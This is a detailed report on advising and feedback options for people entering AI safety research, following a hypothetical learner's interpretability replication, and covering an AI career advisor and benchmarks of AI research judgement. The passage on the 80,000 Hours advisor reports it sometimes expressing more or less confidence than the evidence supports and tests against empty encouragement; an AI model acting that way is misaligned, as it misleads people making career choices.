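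According to the funding bid, Arkose's referrals from within the AI safety community seemed less valuable than its cold emails, presumably because people with friends in the field would have entered it anyway. The response rate to cold emails fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after a new director took over. Arkose put this down to having already written to the most promising people and to the director's British working hours, which suited Americans less well.

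### Successif and long career changes

Successif's clients already have careers, and many have families and mortgages. *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* describes how Successif helps them over weeks or months with strategy, application materials, mock interviews and preparation for conferences. Advisers also check on progress between sessions and help people cope with rejection, though they are not therapists. 80,000 Hours offers little of this practical help.

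By summer 2025, Successif's advisers had held over 400 sessions with more than 200 people. That is about two sessions each, fewer than Successif's description might suggest, although some of those people had probably only just started. The number of people is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of 300 to 400 advisees a year, which may count sessions instead of people or reflect recent growth.

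Successif reports outcomes only as examples. A school principal was offered a research manager job at an AI governance think tank, and a consultant became a research manager at a technical organisation. An engineer was offered a communications job, and a digital designer now directs projects at an alignment organisation. None of these four moved into alignment research itself. Other advisees kept the same kind of work, such as machine-learning engineering, but changed employer. Readers can't calculate a success rate from these examples without knowing how many people tried and failed.

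Successif warns that studying can become a comfortable way to put off applying, and recommends building a portfolio, for example by replicating a paper or working on an open research question. Ruth has already replicated a result, so an adviser there would probably tell her to publish it and start talking to people. One advisee spoke to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. Another volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised for help, and ended up on an advisory board.

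Successif's advisers combine knowledge of AI safety with professional coaching, according to Hautala and JDBauman. They may also know things about the job market that a newcomer cannot look up. Successif explained in *Join our AI program* that it limits what it publishes because it doesn't want to help people who care little about impact get the same jobs.

### AI Safety Quest and its volunteer navigators

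AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation, offers "navigation calls" to newcomers who would be too inexperienced for Arkose or Successif, such as someone who has read a few articles and doesn't know what to do next. A volunteer asks about the newcomer's background and interests, then suggests suitable courses, communities and reading.

Much of this information is public. In a comment on *New homepage for AI safety resources*, one of the navigators wrote that they shared AISafety.com more often than anything else and could run about a third of their calls as a guided tour of it. The site's designers had found that even regular users often knew only one or two of its ten resource pages. Someone who spends an hour clicking through all ten could get part of the benefit of a call, though a navigator can still save them time by ruling out most of what they find there.

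AI Safety Quest does not seem to have published how many calls it holds or what people do afterwards. It could easily find out what they do by asking each person to name the one thing they intend to do next and writing to them a month later.

Sci.STEPS and AI Safety Quest also announced a longer-term programme in *Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS)*. It would match each newcomer with a mentor in July, based on the mentor's background and the newcomer's request, and follow the pairs until October. This is better suited to people who already know what they need help with than to people who are still looking around.

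### Effective Thesis and the choice of a research topic

Effective Thesis helps students choose and carry out a thesis on an important problem, in AI safety or another field. It focuses on topics because a first topic can shape a whole career. Its evaluations cite Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017) as evidence that researchers tend not to move far from the topics they started with.

Effective Thesis is the only one of the four services that routinely offers research feedback. According to its *1:1 Advising*, students can get comments on their topic, research design and writing, discuss their careers, or both. Matching a student with an adviser takes two to three weeks. Students can ask for a particular expert, such as the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who advises people in mathematics and computer science, but their request may not be met.

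Effective Thesis says the experts should have a master's degree, a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of useful research. Their time is limited. One lab leader with expertise in game theory offered graduate students one call each about their research, but Effective Thesis told students on an older page that he would accept at most two contacts a month.

Two evaluations differ on what students gained. Effective Thesis' *Impact Evaluation* (2021) drew on 44 replies to about 104 feedback forms. About a third of respondents said the main benefit was a new topic or research direction. More than half of these students thought there was at most a 40% chance they would have made the change anyway. A year later, 72 students who had applied for coaching rated how much it had helped in different ways. They rated meeting new people and career advice highest, above choosing or refining a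 topic, which surprised Effective Thesis.

The questions differed, so both results could be right. A student may change topic once and count it as the main benefit, while many more students get a useful introduction. The second evaluation also covered only 19% of applicants. Still, it suggests that students may value a research-focused service mostly for the same things that people value in calls with 80,000 Hours.

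Some students did get feedback on their work. Jin Qian came for comments on a PhD proposal about wildlife practices in China's food systems. Her coach helped her narrow it, reviewed her presentation and told her about a fund that later supported a separate project. She credited the proposal with helping her win a scholarship. A master's student in logic and computer science mainly received career advice, and got into the PIBBSS research fellowship after applying at the coach's suggestion. The student guessed an 80% chance of not getting such useful career advice elsewhere.

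Effective Thesis also estimated how many students it had helped this much. It knew of nine recent cases from its feedback form. It multiplied that number by five, because only about a fifth of students had replied, and by three, because only a third had been due to receive the form. This gave an estimate of 135 cases, at about $1,200 each.

The first multiplication assumes that students who did not reply had benefited as often as those who did. In 2021, however, Effective Thesis had guessed that there was little unreported impact among non-respondents. On that assumption, the estimate drops to 27 cases and the cost per case rises to about $5,900. Effective Thesis acknowledged that 135 was probably somewhat too high, but left readers to decide by how much.

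Effective Thesis, too, once paused its coaching for lack of funds. It referred students to outside coaches and to AI Safety Quest, whose navigation calls do not replace comments on a research design. Effective Thesis has since reopened applications. Students who have not settled on a topic can also join an eight-week group programme. *Applications are open*, by Effective Thesis, describes participants spending three to eight hours a week comparing thesis ideas and writing a career plan alongside a few peers.

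### One call or several?

An adviser with time for 300 conversations a year can meet 300 people once or 100 people three times. Meeting people three times is better only if the second and third conversations help at least as much, on average, as a first conversation with somebody new.

Arkose chose to hold a single call with each person so that it could reach more people while keeping each conversation fairly thorough. Its audience probably didn't need a second call. A professor who had never considered alignment research could learn in half an hour that it existed, which parts were close to their own work and who might fund it. A second call would have added less, and Arkose could check on people's goals without one.

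Successif's clients run into trouble later, when applications fail or an interview approaches. After a fifth rejection, a client may get more from an adviser who knows their history than they did from the first session. Nobody has tested this by randomly offering some clients one session and others several. The American college-advising studies suggest some caution, since months of contact with an adviser changed only a few students' choices.

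A second conversation is easiest to justify for research feedback, after the person has tried what the adviser suggested. Effective Thesis allows regular check-ins when both sides agree, but most of its students have only one call.

### Do advisers need research experience?

At Arkose, two people with different backgrounds gave the same kind of call, which allows a rare comparison. Its founder, Vael Gates, had been a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Victoria Brook, who took over in 2024, had a background in medicine and neuroscience and had worked for several small AI safety organisations, including AI Safety Quest. According to Arkose's funding bid, 79% of respondents said a call with Gates had accelerated their involvement, compared with 76% for Brook.

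Only 38 people rated a call with Brook, so the true difference could be more than ten percentage points in either direction. The two advisers also spoke to different people, and Gates had reviewed some of Brook's calls. Even so, the result suggests that someone without a research career in AI can introduce the field to experts about as well as someone who has done academic research.

This doesn't show that Brook could have judged their experiments. Arkose thought its advisers needed to understand the technical literature, and it passed detailed questions to a group of about 40 AI safety experts. Of 14 people who gave feedback on their introductions to these experts, nine had spoken with the expert within six weeks, and all nine found the connection valuable or extremely valuable. Sometimes the first call was enough. Wolfgang Slany, a professor at Graz University of Technology, wrote in a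 testimonial for Arkose that it had been a good opportunity to get feedback on his own ideas.

This division of labour saves experts' time because a generalist can answer questions about funding and jobs and refer only people with something for an expert to assess. It works only if the generalist recognises a technical question and knows who could answer it. Ruth could help by telling a career adviser exactly what she wants checked, such as whether random attention heads would do as well as hers.

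### Who is poorly served

Experience is the most common requirement. On the AISafety.com list, Successif, High Impact Professionals, Impact Academy and Safe AI Germany (for its one-on-one track) all describe their clients as experienced, mid-career or senior. Only Effective Thesis describes its clients as students. 80,000 Hours now also favours experienced applicants.

An undergraduate without machine-learning experience can still get career advice. AI Safety Quest helps newcomers, and Probably Good accepts applicants at every career stage, including those just beginning to explore. AI Safety Poland offers 30-minute consultations to university students and to anyone who is motivated but unsure where to start. Research feedback is harder to get, because such a student may have no thesis to discuss with Effective Thesis and no experiment to show a specialist. A course or reading group would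 probably help more than another call.

Location matters too. The national and city groups that Hautala and JDBauman profile are in Germany, Norway, Sweden, France, Switzerland and Washington, DC. The Swiss group advises only 15 to 30 people a year but can quickly introduce them to alignment researchers in Zurich. People in Africa, Asia and Latin America can book online calls, but an adviser in London may not know which professors near them would supervise them. Effective Thesis has partly filled this gap. Its *Key Services* advertised student-led groups on AI safety in Southeast Asia and at universities in Nigeria and Uganda.

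Since Arkose closed, senior machine-learning researchers have also had fewer people inviting them into the field. They can apply to Successif, but a professor who has never thought about alignment is unlikely to apply for help entering it.

Ruth falls into a different gap because she has too little time for a long programme and is no longer a student. Effective Thesis would at most discuss her career, and only if she had graduated recently. Successif might take her if she has worked for five years, and AI Safety Quest would certainly talk to her. But none of the services still open would routinely examine her acronym result, so her remaining options are Gurkenglas and the researchers who independently take calls from strangers.

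## Office hours and open calls offered by researchers

A few researchers publish a booking link and talk to almost anyone who uses it. For Ruth, this is the most direct way to reach someone who can judge her experiment, because no organisation has to select or match her first. But some take only certain kinds of question, and many offers last at most a few months.

### Calls that strangers can book

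Gurkenglas sets the fewest conditions, since anyone who found the post could book. In *Would you like me to debug your math?* (2021), Gurkenglas offered to watch people's screens while they worked and look for weaknesses in their code or the maths behind it. Gurkenglas renewed the offer in January 2025 in *I'm offering free math consultations!* and reported that most callers wanted tips on their coding. The most useful tip was usually to run the program in a debugger, which pauses it step by step and shows the value of each variable. Gurkenglas thinks programmers are often wrong about what their program does and measure too little to notice. Ruth could use such a call to check that her script switches off the attention heads she thinks it does.

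*In the spirit of the season, you can book a call* (Riggs, 2024) offered calls to anyone working on interpretability. Riggs had burnt out on coding but could happily talk about research for eight hours a day, and so set aside at least 20 hours for the calls that December. Callers could book up to an hour and ask for a review of their paper or code, ideas for next steps or help presenting results. Riggs knew most about sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily.

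Machine-learning researchers outside alignment make similar offers. In *AI Office Hours*, Sodhani (2025) offers students, engineers and researchers 15-minute slots to discuss early research ideas, side projects, study plans and careers. Sodhani won't debug code, review full papers or long drafts, supervise projects or refer people for jobs.

Eric Jang, then a Google researcher without a PhD, offered something closer to supervision. His *Free Office Hours for Non-Traditional ML Researchers* (Jang, 2020) let people without PhDs book 15 minutes every week or two. They had to send a CV, their goals for the calls and a research idea in a couple of sentences. Jang wanted to teach them to design experiments and write papers, and discouraged questions about getting a job at Google.

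Saleh's *Researchers with Open Offices* lists about 20 more people in machine learning who talk to strangers, several of them for one or two hours a week. None of them names alignment or interpretability as a topic, but many could still tell Ruth that her experiment lacks a comparison.

Carson Jones offered alignment researchers hour-long conversations about working more effectively. Jones had spent four years in operations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was not a researcher, so the calls consisted mainly of questions that helped people make their own plans. Procrastination and lack of motivation were probably the most common complaints. Such a call might help Ruth protect her evenings for research, but she wouldn't learn from it whether her result was real.

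### Drop-in hours and small groups

Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, has hosted *AI Safety & Biosecurity Career Pivot Office Hours*, where people could drop by to talk about moving into either field. The hosts hoped visitors would leave with suitable resources, next steps or an introduction. Softmax's *Alignment Hours* would be a better choice for discussing research. These monthly gatherings at the company's San Francisco office are for researchers and engineers who think seriously about alignment.

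*[Weekly Event] Alignment Researcher Coffee Time (in Walled Garden)* announced an hour-long meetup each Monday in a virtual space, so that researchers could talk to a range of people without waiting for the next big event. By default it was for members of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and their guests. The organiser did not want to explain the basics of AI risk every week, but also welcomed people who had read some of the forum's posts and were beginning to understand the field.

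### Matched mentoring

Some organisations match newcomers with suitable mentors. FAR AI's *AI Safety and Alignment Mentoring* looked for software engineers, researchers and business specialists with at least five years' experience. After a trial conversation, each pair could choose a single in-depth session or regular meetings for two to three months. FAR AI told prospective mentors that they would also learn about current safety research, so a mentor might be an excellent engineer but unfamiliar with topics such as attention heads.

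Sci.STEPS and AI Safety Quest planned six meetings for each pair in their MAGIS pilot. Their later *Call for mentors from AI Safety and academia* asks mentors for at least two hours a month for three months. If a match doesn't feel right, the organisers try to find another, and a mentor without a suitable partner can skip the season.

AI Plans, which runs an alignment programme, lets people choose their own adviser. Its *Advisors* page lists seven people, five with a booking link. Appointments open "as time becomes available", according to the page. Ruth should read the profiles first because the advisers' backgrounds differ. One adviser, Kabir Kumar, helped write a course on comparing the internals of two models, while another is doing a PhD in mechanical engineering.

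### Which offers still run

The table covers offers whose recent status is reasonably clear.

| Offer | Form | Time offered | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurkenglas | Bookable call | No stated limit, and usually happy to talk again | Listed as active in March 2026 |
| Sodhani | Bookable call | Six 15-minute slots a month | Increased from four slots in January 2026 |
| Riggs | Bookable call | At least 20 hours in one month | December 2024 only |
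| Softmax | Small group | One gathering a month | Gatherings on 4 and 25 February |
| AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS | Matched mentoring | At least two hours a month for three months | Looking for mentors around late 2025 |

In December 2026, Gurkenglas and Sodhani look like Ruth's best chances of a prompt conversation. Coffee Time dates from the early 2020s and may no longer be available. It would be safer for her to write to Jones, FAR AI, Mox or AI Plans before relying on any of them.

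### Thirty minutes on Ruth's replication

Suppose an interpretability researcher gives Ruth half an hour. The day before, she sends one page containing:

- **Her question.** Do these five heads really complete the acronyms, and what should I test next?
- **Her method.** She switched off each head in turn, replacing its output with its average over many texts. She kept the five heads whose loss did most damage, then switched off all five together.
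- **Her result.** The model gave the right final letter for 160 of 200 phrases (80%) with every head working and for 70 (35%) without the five.
- **What she changed.** She wrote her own list of phrases instead of using the published one.
- **What she hasn't done.** She hasn't compared these heads with any others.
- **Her plan.** She wants to repeat the experiment on a larger model, which would take about two months of evenings.
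- **Links** to the original paper and her code.

The page leaves out her job offer and reading history, which the researcher doesn't need. A health research programme in Hawaii has planned hour-long sessions on the same principle. *Health Disparities Investigator Development through a Team-Science Pilot Projects Program* describes how the investigator picks one of ten parts of a project for a panel of experts to discuss and sends all the relevant material beforehand.

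The table below shows how the call might go if the researcher has spent five minutes reading Ruth's page (middle column) and if the researcher hasn't read it (right-hand column).

| | Minutes with the page | Minutes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the question | 2 | 3 |
| Explaining the experiment | 5 | 15 |
| Looking for flaws | 13 | 7 |
| Choosing the next test | 7 | 3 |
| Agreeing what to send afterwards | 3 | 2 |

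With the page, they spend 20 minutes on flaws and the next test instead of 10. The researcher can also ask better questions, because Ruth probably wouldn't think to mention how she chose the heads if she explained everything aloud.

The researcher soon notices that Ruth hasn't compared these five heads with other sets of five. If switching off any five heads also cut accuracy to about 35%, Ruth would have learned only that the model performs badly without five of its heads. She should repeat the test with many randomly chosen sets of five.

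Another problem is that Ruth used the same 200 phrases to choose the heads and to measure their effect. Some heads will have looked important by luck, so the fall from 80% to 35% is probably exaggerated. She needs to measure it again on new phrases.

Then the researcher remembers past work on attention heads that copy text from earlier in a passage. If some of Ruth's prompts already contain the acronym, the heads she is studying may just be copying it. She can check this in a few minutes by searching her prompts.

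These objections also change her plan. Repeating the experiment on a larger model would take two months and solve none of the three problems, while the new tests might take three evenings.

### What the researcher cannot check

A bug could undermine all of this. If Ruth's code numbers the heads from one and the model numbers them from zero, she may be switching off the wrong heads and still getting a believable fall in accuracy. The researcher could find the bug only by reading the code or watching it run. Half an hour might be enough to check one suspicious function, but not the whole project.

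The data is no easier to check. Ruth may have repeated a phrase or used acronyms so common that the model has memorised them. The researcher could spot an obvious problem from ten example prompts on her page, but would have to trust her about the other 190.

In half an hour, a mathematician can ask whether a theorem is plausible, try a simple case or recall a known counterexample, but can't verify a forty-page proof. Gurkenglas advises people whose maths involves no code to write some, so that they can see how the maths behaves on examples. A failed example would show that the theorem is wrong, though successful ones wouldn't prove it.

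So Ruth might do better with two short calls with different people. An interpretability researcher could examine her question and comparisons, and Gurkenglas could watch her run the code.

### What a second meeting adds

Two weeks later, Ruth has run the tests. On 200 new phrases, none with the acronym earlier in the prompt, accuracy falls from 80% to 46% without her five heads. Without five random heads, it falls to 74% on average. Her heads matter, but less than she first thought.

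Ruth and the researcher can now discuss how the model still gets nearly half the phrases right, which they couldn't have known about in the first call. Other heads may do the same job when the main ones are missing, or the model may have memorised some of the acronyms. Ruth can tell these explanations apart by testing invented phrases, whose acronyms the model cannot have seen.

Ruth ran the tests and reported that her effect had shrunk, which also gives the researcher better evidence of her ability than a good conversation would. It might justify an introduction to a colleague. *Announcing AI safety Mentors and Mentees*, which describes a matched mentoring scheme begun in 2022, lists references for jobs and programmes among the benefits of continued contact.

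Not every offer allows a second meeting. Sodhani opens slots only a month ahead, partly to prevent repeated sign-ups. If Ruth can't book again, she could email the researcher the three percentages and one question that would take a few minutes to answer.

### Why there are so few offers

*Announcing AI safety Mentors and Mentees* mentions that mentors answer messages between meetings, which adds to the time they spend on scheduled calls. A mentor who meets six people for half an hour every two weeks spends an hour and a half a week on calls alone. In the scheme's pilot, three of the five mentors thought it had been worth their time. The other two were unsure, but thought it would be worthwhile under slightly different conditions.

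Experts also get tired of answering the same questions. The alignment researcher Andrew Critch has an *FAQ* to send to people who email, with an apology for not replying personally. *AGI safety career advice* likewise began as a summary of the advice its author gave most often. Writing the answers down is sensible, since a page can help thousands of people instead of the one on a call. Ruth should therefore read what a researcher has published before booking a call, and use the call for questions no general guide could cover.

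MLC, a group that supports machine-learning researchers, including people without an institution, names eight hosts on its *Machine Learning Office Hours* page but gives a booking link for only one. Missed appointments waste time that the researcher could have given to somebody else. In a long notice on the page, MLC reminds people that volunteers give up part of their day for each booking and that visitors are responsible for setting an alarm.

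Yet some researchers want more people to book calls. Gurkenglas got five meetings from about 280 views of the 2021 post and hoped for a higher percentage. One person who benefited said they would probably not have booked after reading the post alone, because they would have doubted that their work was worth a stranger's time and would not have known what they were missing. In 2025 another reader told Gurkenglas that the new post was confusing and that people might not understand the offer. Sodhani, by contrast, added slots after an enthusiastic response. Part of the shortage therefore comes from a lack of information, since a newcomer may be looking for an expert while a willing one has open slots.

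Offers also tend to depend on circumstances that change. Riggs had free time because of burnout, while Jones wanted practice and hoped to be paid for such conversations one day. When the researcher recovers or finds a job, the free calls may stop, and nobody has a duty to take down the link. An offer can also still be open when it appears to have lapsed. Someone asked under Gurkenglas's 2021 post whether the offer still stood. It did, but Gurkenglas realised only when rereading the comments a year later that the question had never been answered publicly.

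### What people got out of the calls

The evidence from AI researchers is mostly self-reported. In *ML Office Hours, v.2.0*, Jang reports mentoring about 100 people and helping some get their first machine-learning job offers and many choose more important research questions. Jang doesn't say how many got jobs, and people who seek out a mentor may be unusually determined.

Some of Gurkenglas's callers left detailed praise, mostly for help with programming. One, who had spent 120 days building a mobile app, expected the new way of debugging to save hundreds of hours. By early 2025, Gurkenglas could remember only four people who had written such comments.

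Three people who had finished or nearly finished the mentoring scheme's pilot estimated that it had raised their chance of going deeper into AI safety by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points and saved them zero, three and ten months. All three had also received funding and put in 50 to 100 hours, so these gains can't all be attributed to the meetings. Still, some mentors were surprised by how much half an hour every two weeks could help.

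### One-off consultations in statistics

Medical researchers have long taken projects to statisticians for short consultations, and universities have studied these services more closely than anyone has studied alignment office hours. *4183 Micro-consults* (Taylor and Stewart, 2020) describes a service with slots even shorter than Ruth's. The University of California, Davis replaced an informal weekly drop-in hour with two weekly hours divided into six 20-minute appointments. Consultations rose from 91 a year to 171 in 2014 and then averaged 150 a year. If the service ran for 50 weeks a year, about half of its 300 slots went unused, even though it was already established and advertised every month.

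The Davis statisticians use the appointments partly to work out who needs more help. In a user survey, several researchers said the consultations had helped them publish or win funding. But 57% of consultations were about analysing or interpreting data and only 29% were about study design or sample size, so many people presumably came too late to change how they had collected their data.

*Advancing translational science through biostatistics, epidemiology, and research design consultations* (Rajgopal, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of researchers and statisticians after 62 free consultations in Georgia. Of the 26 researchers who replied, 69% were extremely satisfied and 19% somewhat satisfied. The statisticians were less content with how the meetings went, because some clients arrived unprepared, without clear goals or enough data, and others missed appointments. They said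 65% of consultations needed more than one session.

One researcher complained that a consultant "did not understand our project" and so could not answer questions about it. Satisfied clients may have been more likely to reply. Rajgopal and colleagues did not check whether the advice led to publications or grants.

*Developing a biostatistical support system in a resource-restricted academic institution in Africa* (Chirwa, Kramer and Libhaber, 2015) describes a cheaper arrangement in Johannesburg. Master's and doctoral students with good quantitative skills held walk-in consultations for nine hours a week and referred harder cases to senior statisticians. Publications and graduations at the university rose over the same period, but Chirwa and colleagues caution that the support may not have caused this. Alignment groups could copy the arrangement. A doctoral student in interpretability could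 have spotted Ruth's missing comparison and referred her to a senior colleague for the harder question of how the model compensates for the missing heads.

Short meetings between scientists can have lasting effects. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned scientists to rooms at a medical imaging symposium, used electronic badges to record who talked to whom, and followed their publications for six years. Scientists who talked and shared some interests went on to write an estimated 1.2 more papers together. But scientists from the same field who talked wrote fewer papers together and cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors. These were established scientists looking for collaborators, so the results may not apply to newcomers seeking comments. Still, they are a reason for Ruth to approach people who work near her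 topic as well as those who work on exactly the same thing.

### Comments on work that nobody has read

Critics of brief expert advice can cite the Georgia client whose consultant misunderstood the project. An expert who hasn't read the work may object to a mistake the newcomer didn't make, or miss the real one. The newcomer may follow the advice anyway because of who gave it.

Careful reading seems to help. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* reports a randomised trial in which some manuscripts got a statistician as an extra reviewer. This significantly improved 10 of the 36 measured aspects of quality, with the largest gains in quantitative methods and clear reporting. Suggesting that reviewers use a checklist improved only two aspects and made two others worse. The trial suggests that a list of common mistakes is a poor substitute for an expert who reads the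 manuscript, though it did not test comments from experts who hadn't read it.

Advice can save the most time before the work exists, when there is no manuscript to read. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers* cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who compared consulting a statistician after an experiment to asking for a post-mortem, since the statistician can perhaps say only "what the experiment died of". An expert could tell from one page that Ruth's plan to spend two months on a larger model was a mistake. Even a one-in-ten chance of saving two months is worth about six days, which justifies spending half an hour.

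Each argument is right about a different kind of comment. "Try five random heads" is useful even from someone who has misunderstood part of the project, because Ruth can test it in an evening. "This isn't worth pursuing" is much riskier, because it gives her nothing to test. If she hears that, she should ask what result would change the expert's mind and, if the test is quick, run it before giving up.

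## The 80,000 Hours AI advisor and AI feedback on research

An AI system can read all of Ruth's work the evening she sends it, which few researchers could do for a stranger. 80,000 Hours now offers an AI career advisor to anyone, and Ruth can paste her experiment into any leading chatbot and ask for comments.

### How the AI advisor works

Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) announced the AI advisor on 3 September in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*. Users don't have to apply, and creating an account takes about a minute. 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* recommends it as a first step for newcomers, who can apply to the human advisors later.

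The advisor runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable, though the team may switch when a better model appears. The advisor can search the 80,000 Hours job board, remember what users tell it, and email them about things like deadlines. JP Addison, who wrote the announcement, dislikes thinking about careers and expects the emails to help people who feel the same way. Users can also choose to add their details to the headhunting database, which staff search when an employer wants candidates, sometimes for jobs that are not public.

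The sign-up page describes the advisor as "trained on our research", which is only loosely true. Fable's original training already covered much of this material. The team has not trained its own version of the model, because Anthropic doesn't allow that, or built a system to look up 80,000 Hours articles for each answer. It tells the model to search when details or recency matter, as with fellowship deadlines, which Ruth should still check on each programme's own page.

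In Addison's experience, the advisor will help someone who wants a job in animal welfare find one, but will bring up AI safety if asked which problem to prioritise. 80,000 Hours warns users that administrators may review conversations, so Ruth may hesitate to mention her savings or visa, although the right answer depends on both.

### Testing for empty encouragement

Ruth could put the same questions to an ordinary chatbot. Addison admits that this is strong competition and suggests trying both, but thinks the advisor's main advantage is honesty about whether a job suits someone. To check this, the team wrote scenarios about a "rationally pessimistic user", who correctly suspects that a job is too much of a stretch for now. If Ruth doubted that she could lead an interpretability team next year, for example, the advisor should agree and tell her what experience she would need first, rather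 than offer meaningless encouragement.

Addison and colleagues do not report how often the advisor passes. The test they describe also covers only one kind of mistake, since an advisor that discouraged everybody would do well on it. Some newcomers underrate their work, so adding scenarios in which a strong candidate wrongly doubts their ability would show whether the advisor had become too discouraging.

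Addison has seen the advisor write things the team does not want, including statements that express more or less confidence than the evidence supports. Such a statement might lead Ruth to turn down a job for a fellowship she is unlikely to get. Addison calls the advisor experimental and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

### Two ratings of about 6 out of 7

The AI advisor's average rating is 6.0 out of 7, from 911 responses. Calls with the human advisors averaged 6.03 in 2024. These averages can't show which service is better, or whether the two are about equally good.

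The AI advisor asks "How are you finding your experience?" after its fourth message and requests a rating. People who leave before then never see the question, and those who stay may be rating a conversation that has barely begun. If 900 people gave it a 6, and another 300 who gave up earlier would have given it a 3, the average across everyone would be 5.25 rather than 6. Collecting more responses would not fix this, because the disappointed users would still be missing. The human advisers' figure comes from a different question, about how useful a call was.

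The human service also selects people it expects to help, while the AI advisor takes everyone, including people the human service has rejected. One rejected applicant called the decision "understandable but still disappointing" and was grateful for the alternative. Someone with no other option may be easier to please than someone who has waited three weeks for a call.

Neither rating measures what happened to anyone's career. A randomised trial of career calls could measure this if it also gave some applicants the AI advisor, similar to how the Kenyan trial compares human and AI guidance.

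### What a human adviser still adds

The AI advisor can tell Ruth which organisations are hiring, but a human adviser can write to someone who works at one of them. A chatbot cannot give the trusted personal recommendation that employers in AI safety look for. The headhunting database partly makes up for this, but Ruth would have to wait for a suitable job to come up and for staff to notice her. An adviser could introduce her on the day of the call.

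Ruth could use the AI advisor to prepare for her call with a human advisor. One user found it most helpful for early brainstorming and organising their thoughts. If she has already compared the job with a research programme, she can use the call to ask for a contact.

A commenter on *AI Uplift for Careers* suggested that the AI advisor could also help decide who gets a human call. Staff learn little about a person from the application form and would learn more from several long conversations. But if users knew that the conversations affected their chances, they might try to impress the advisor and stop admitting their doubts, which would make its advice worse.

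### Can AI judge which experiment to run next?

The most relevant test of AI feedback on research is TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026. It measures how well AI models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what questions might have prompted these proposals and added some of their own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 of the questions. Four of the ten safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, before and after discussing it.

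The researchers often disagreed, so Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest pairs of proposals, those that one researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion and felt strongly confident about. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and for each one they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

To estimate how well a human would do, they compared these answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Those scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Because there were so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only just better than chance. It did better when it thought for longer, up from 48% on its lowest effort setting.

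Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place both among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests evidently does not guarantee this kind of judgement.

Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question. The researchers had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

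Ruth faces this harder kind of choice because her possible next experiments all address the same question about acronyms. If she wants an AI's opinion, she could describe two plans without saying what prompted them and ask which is better, then ask again in a new conversation with the order reversed. If the answer changes, she should ignore it.

A reader of the post by Baig and colleagues objected that the test gave neither the researchers nor Fable a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable wrote little and could not search the web. More time might improve both scores. The answers counted as correct are also only opinions, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right.

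Other evidence makes it less likely that models find promising ideas that experts miss. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered similar topics and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. They rated proposals unlike any human paper lowest. Published papers have an advantage here because failed projects often go unpublished, but that would not explain why the most unusual AI proposals were rated lower than the other AI proposals.

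Models also have habits that could mislead Ruth. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models a research goal and some results and asked which direction to pursue next. When the models disagreed with the human authors' proposed direction, they often favoured scaling up or generalising the work. Ruth's original plan to spend two months on a larger model was a step of this kind, so a chatbot might well have approved it. Asking a second chatbot might not have helped, because different models shared some of these preferences.

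### Checking code, statistics and proofs

AI is much stronger when a test can show whether an answer is right. P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. The problems were fixed in advance, so participants didn't have to decide whether they were worth solving. Participants designed experiments, interpreted the results and used them to choose the next experiment. *TasteVal* measured how much computing participants needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

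Anthropic found something similar in alignment research, where its AI agents could also measure whether a method worked. The agents developed ways to reduce ten failures in models, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems. Finding a mistake in a learner's proof is a different task from solving a problem, but a model this capable should be able to follow most proofs line by line. For more certainty, the learner can ask it to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The learner then has to check that the Lean theorem is the one they meant to prove.

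AI is well suited to checking Ruth's code and data, because an AI agent could read every line and search all 200 phrases for duplicates, while a researcher on a half-hour call can inspect only a small part. If its review suggests that her code switches off the wrong heads, she should ask for a test she can run herself. The test could switch off one head and print the output of every head in that layer. Only that head's output should change, and its new value should be its average.

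The agent could also extend the random comparison by switching off 100 random sets of five heads. Suppose none lowers accuracy on the new phrases as much as Ruth's set does. If her heads were no more important than a random set, this would happen only about once in 101 tries. That would be good evidence that her heads matter, though it would not show how the model uses them.

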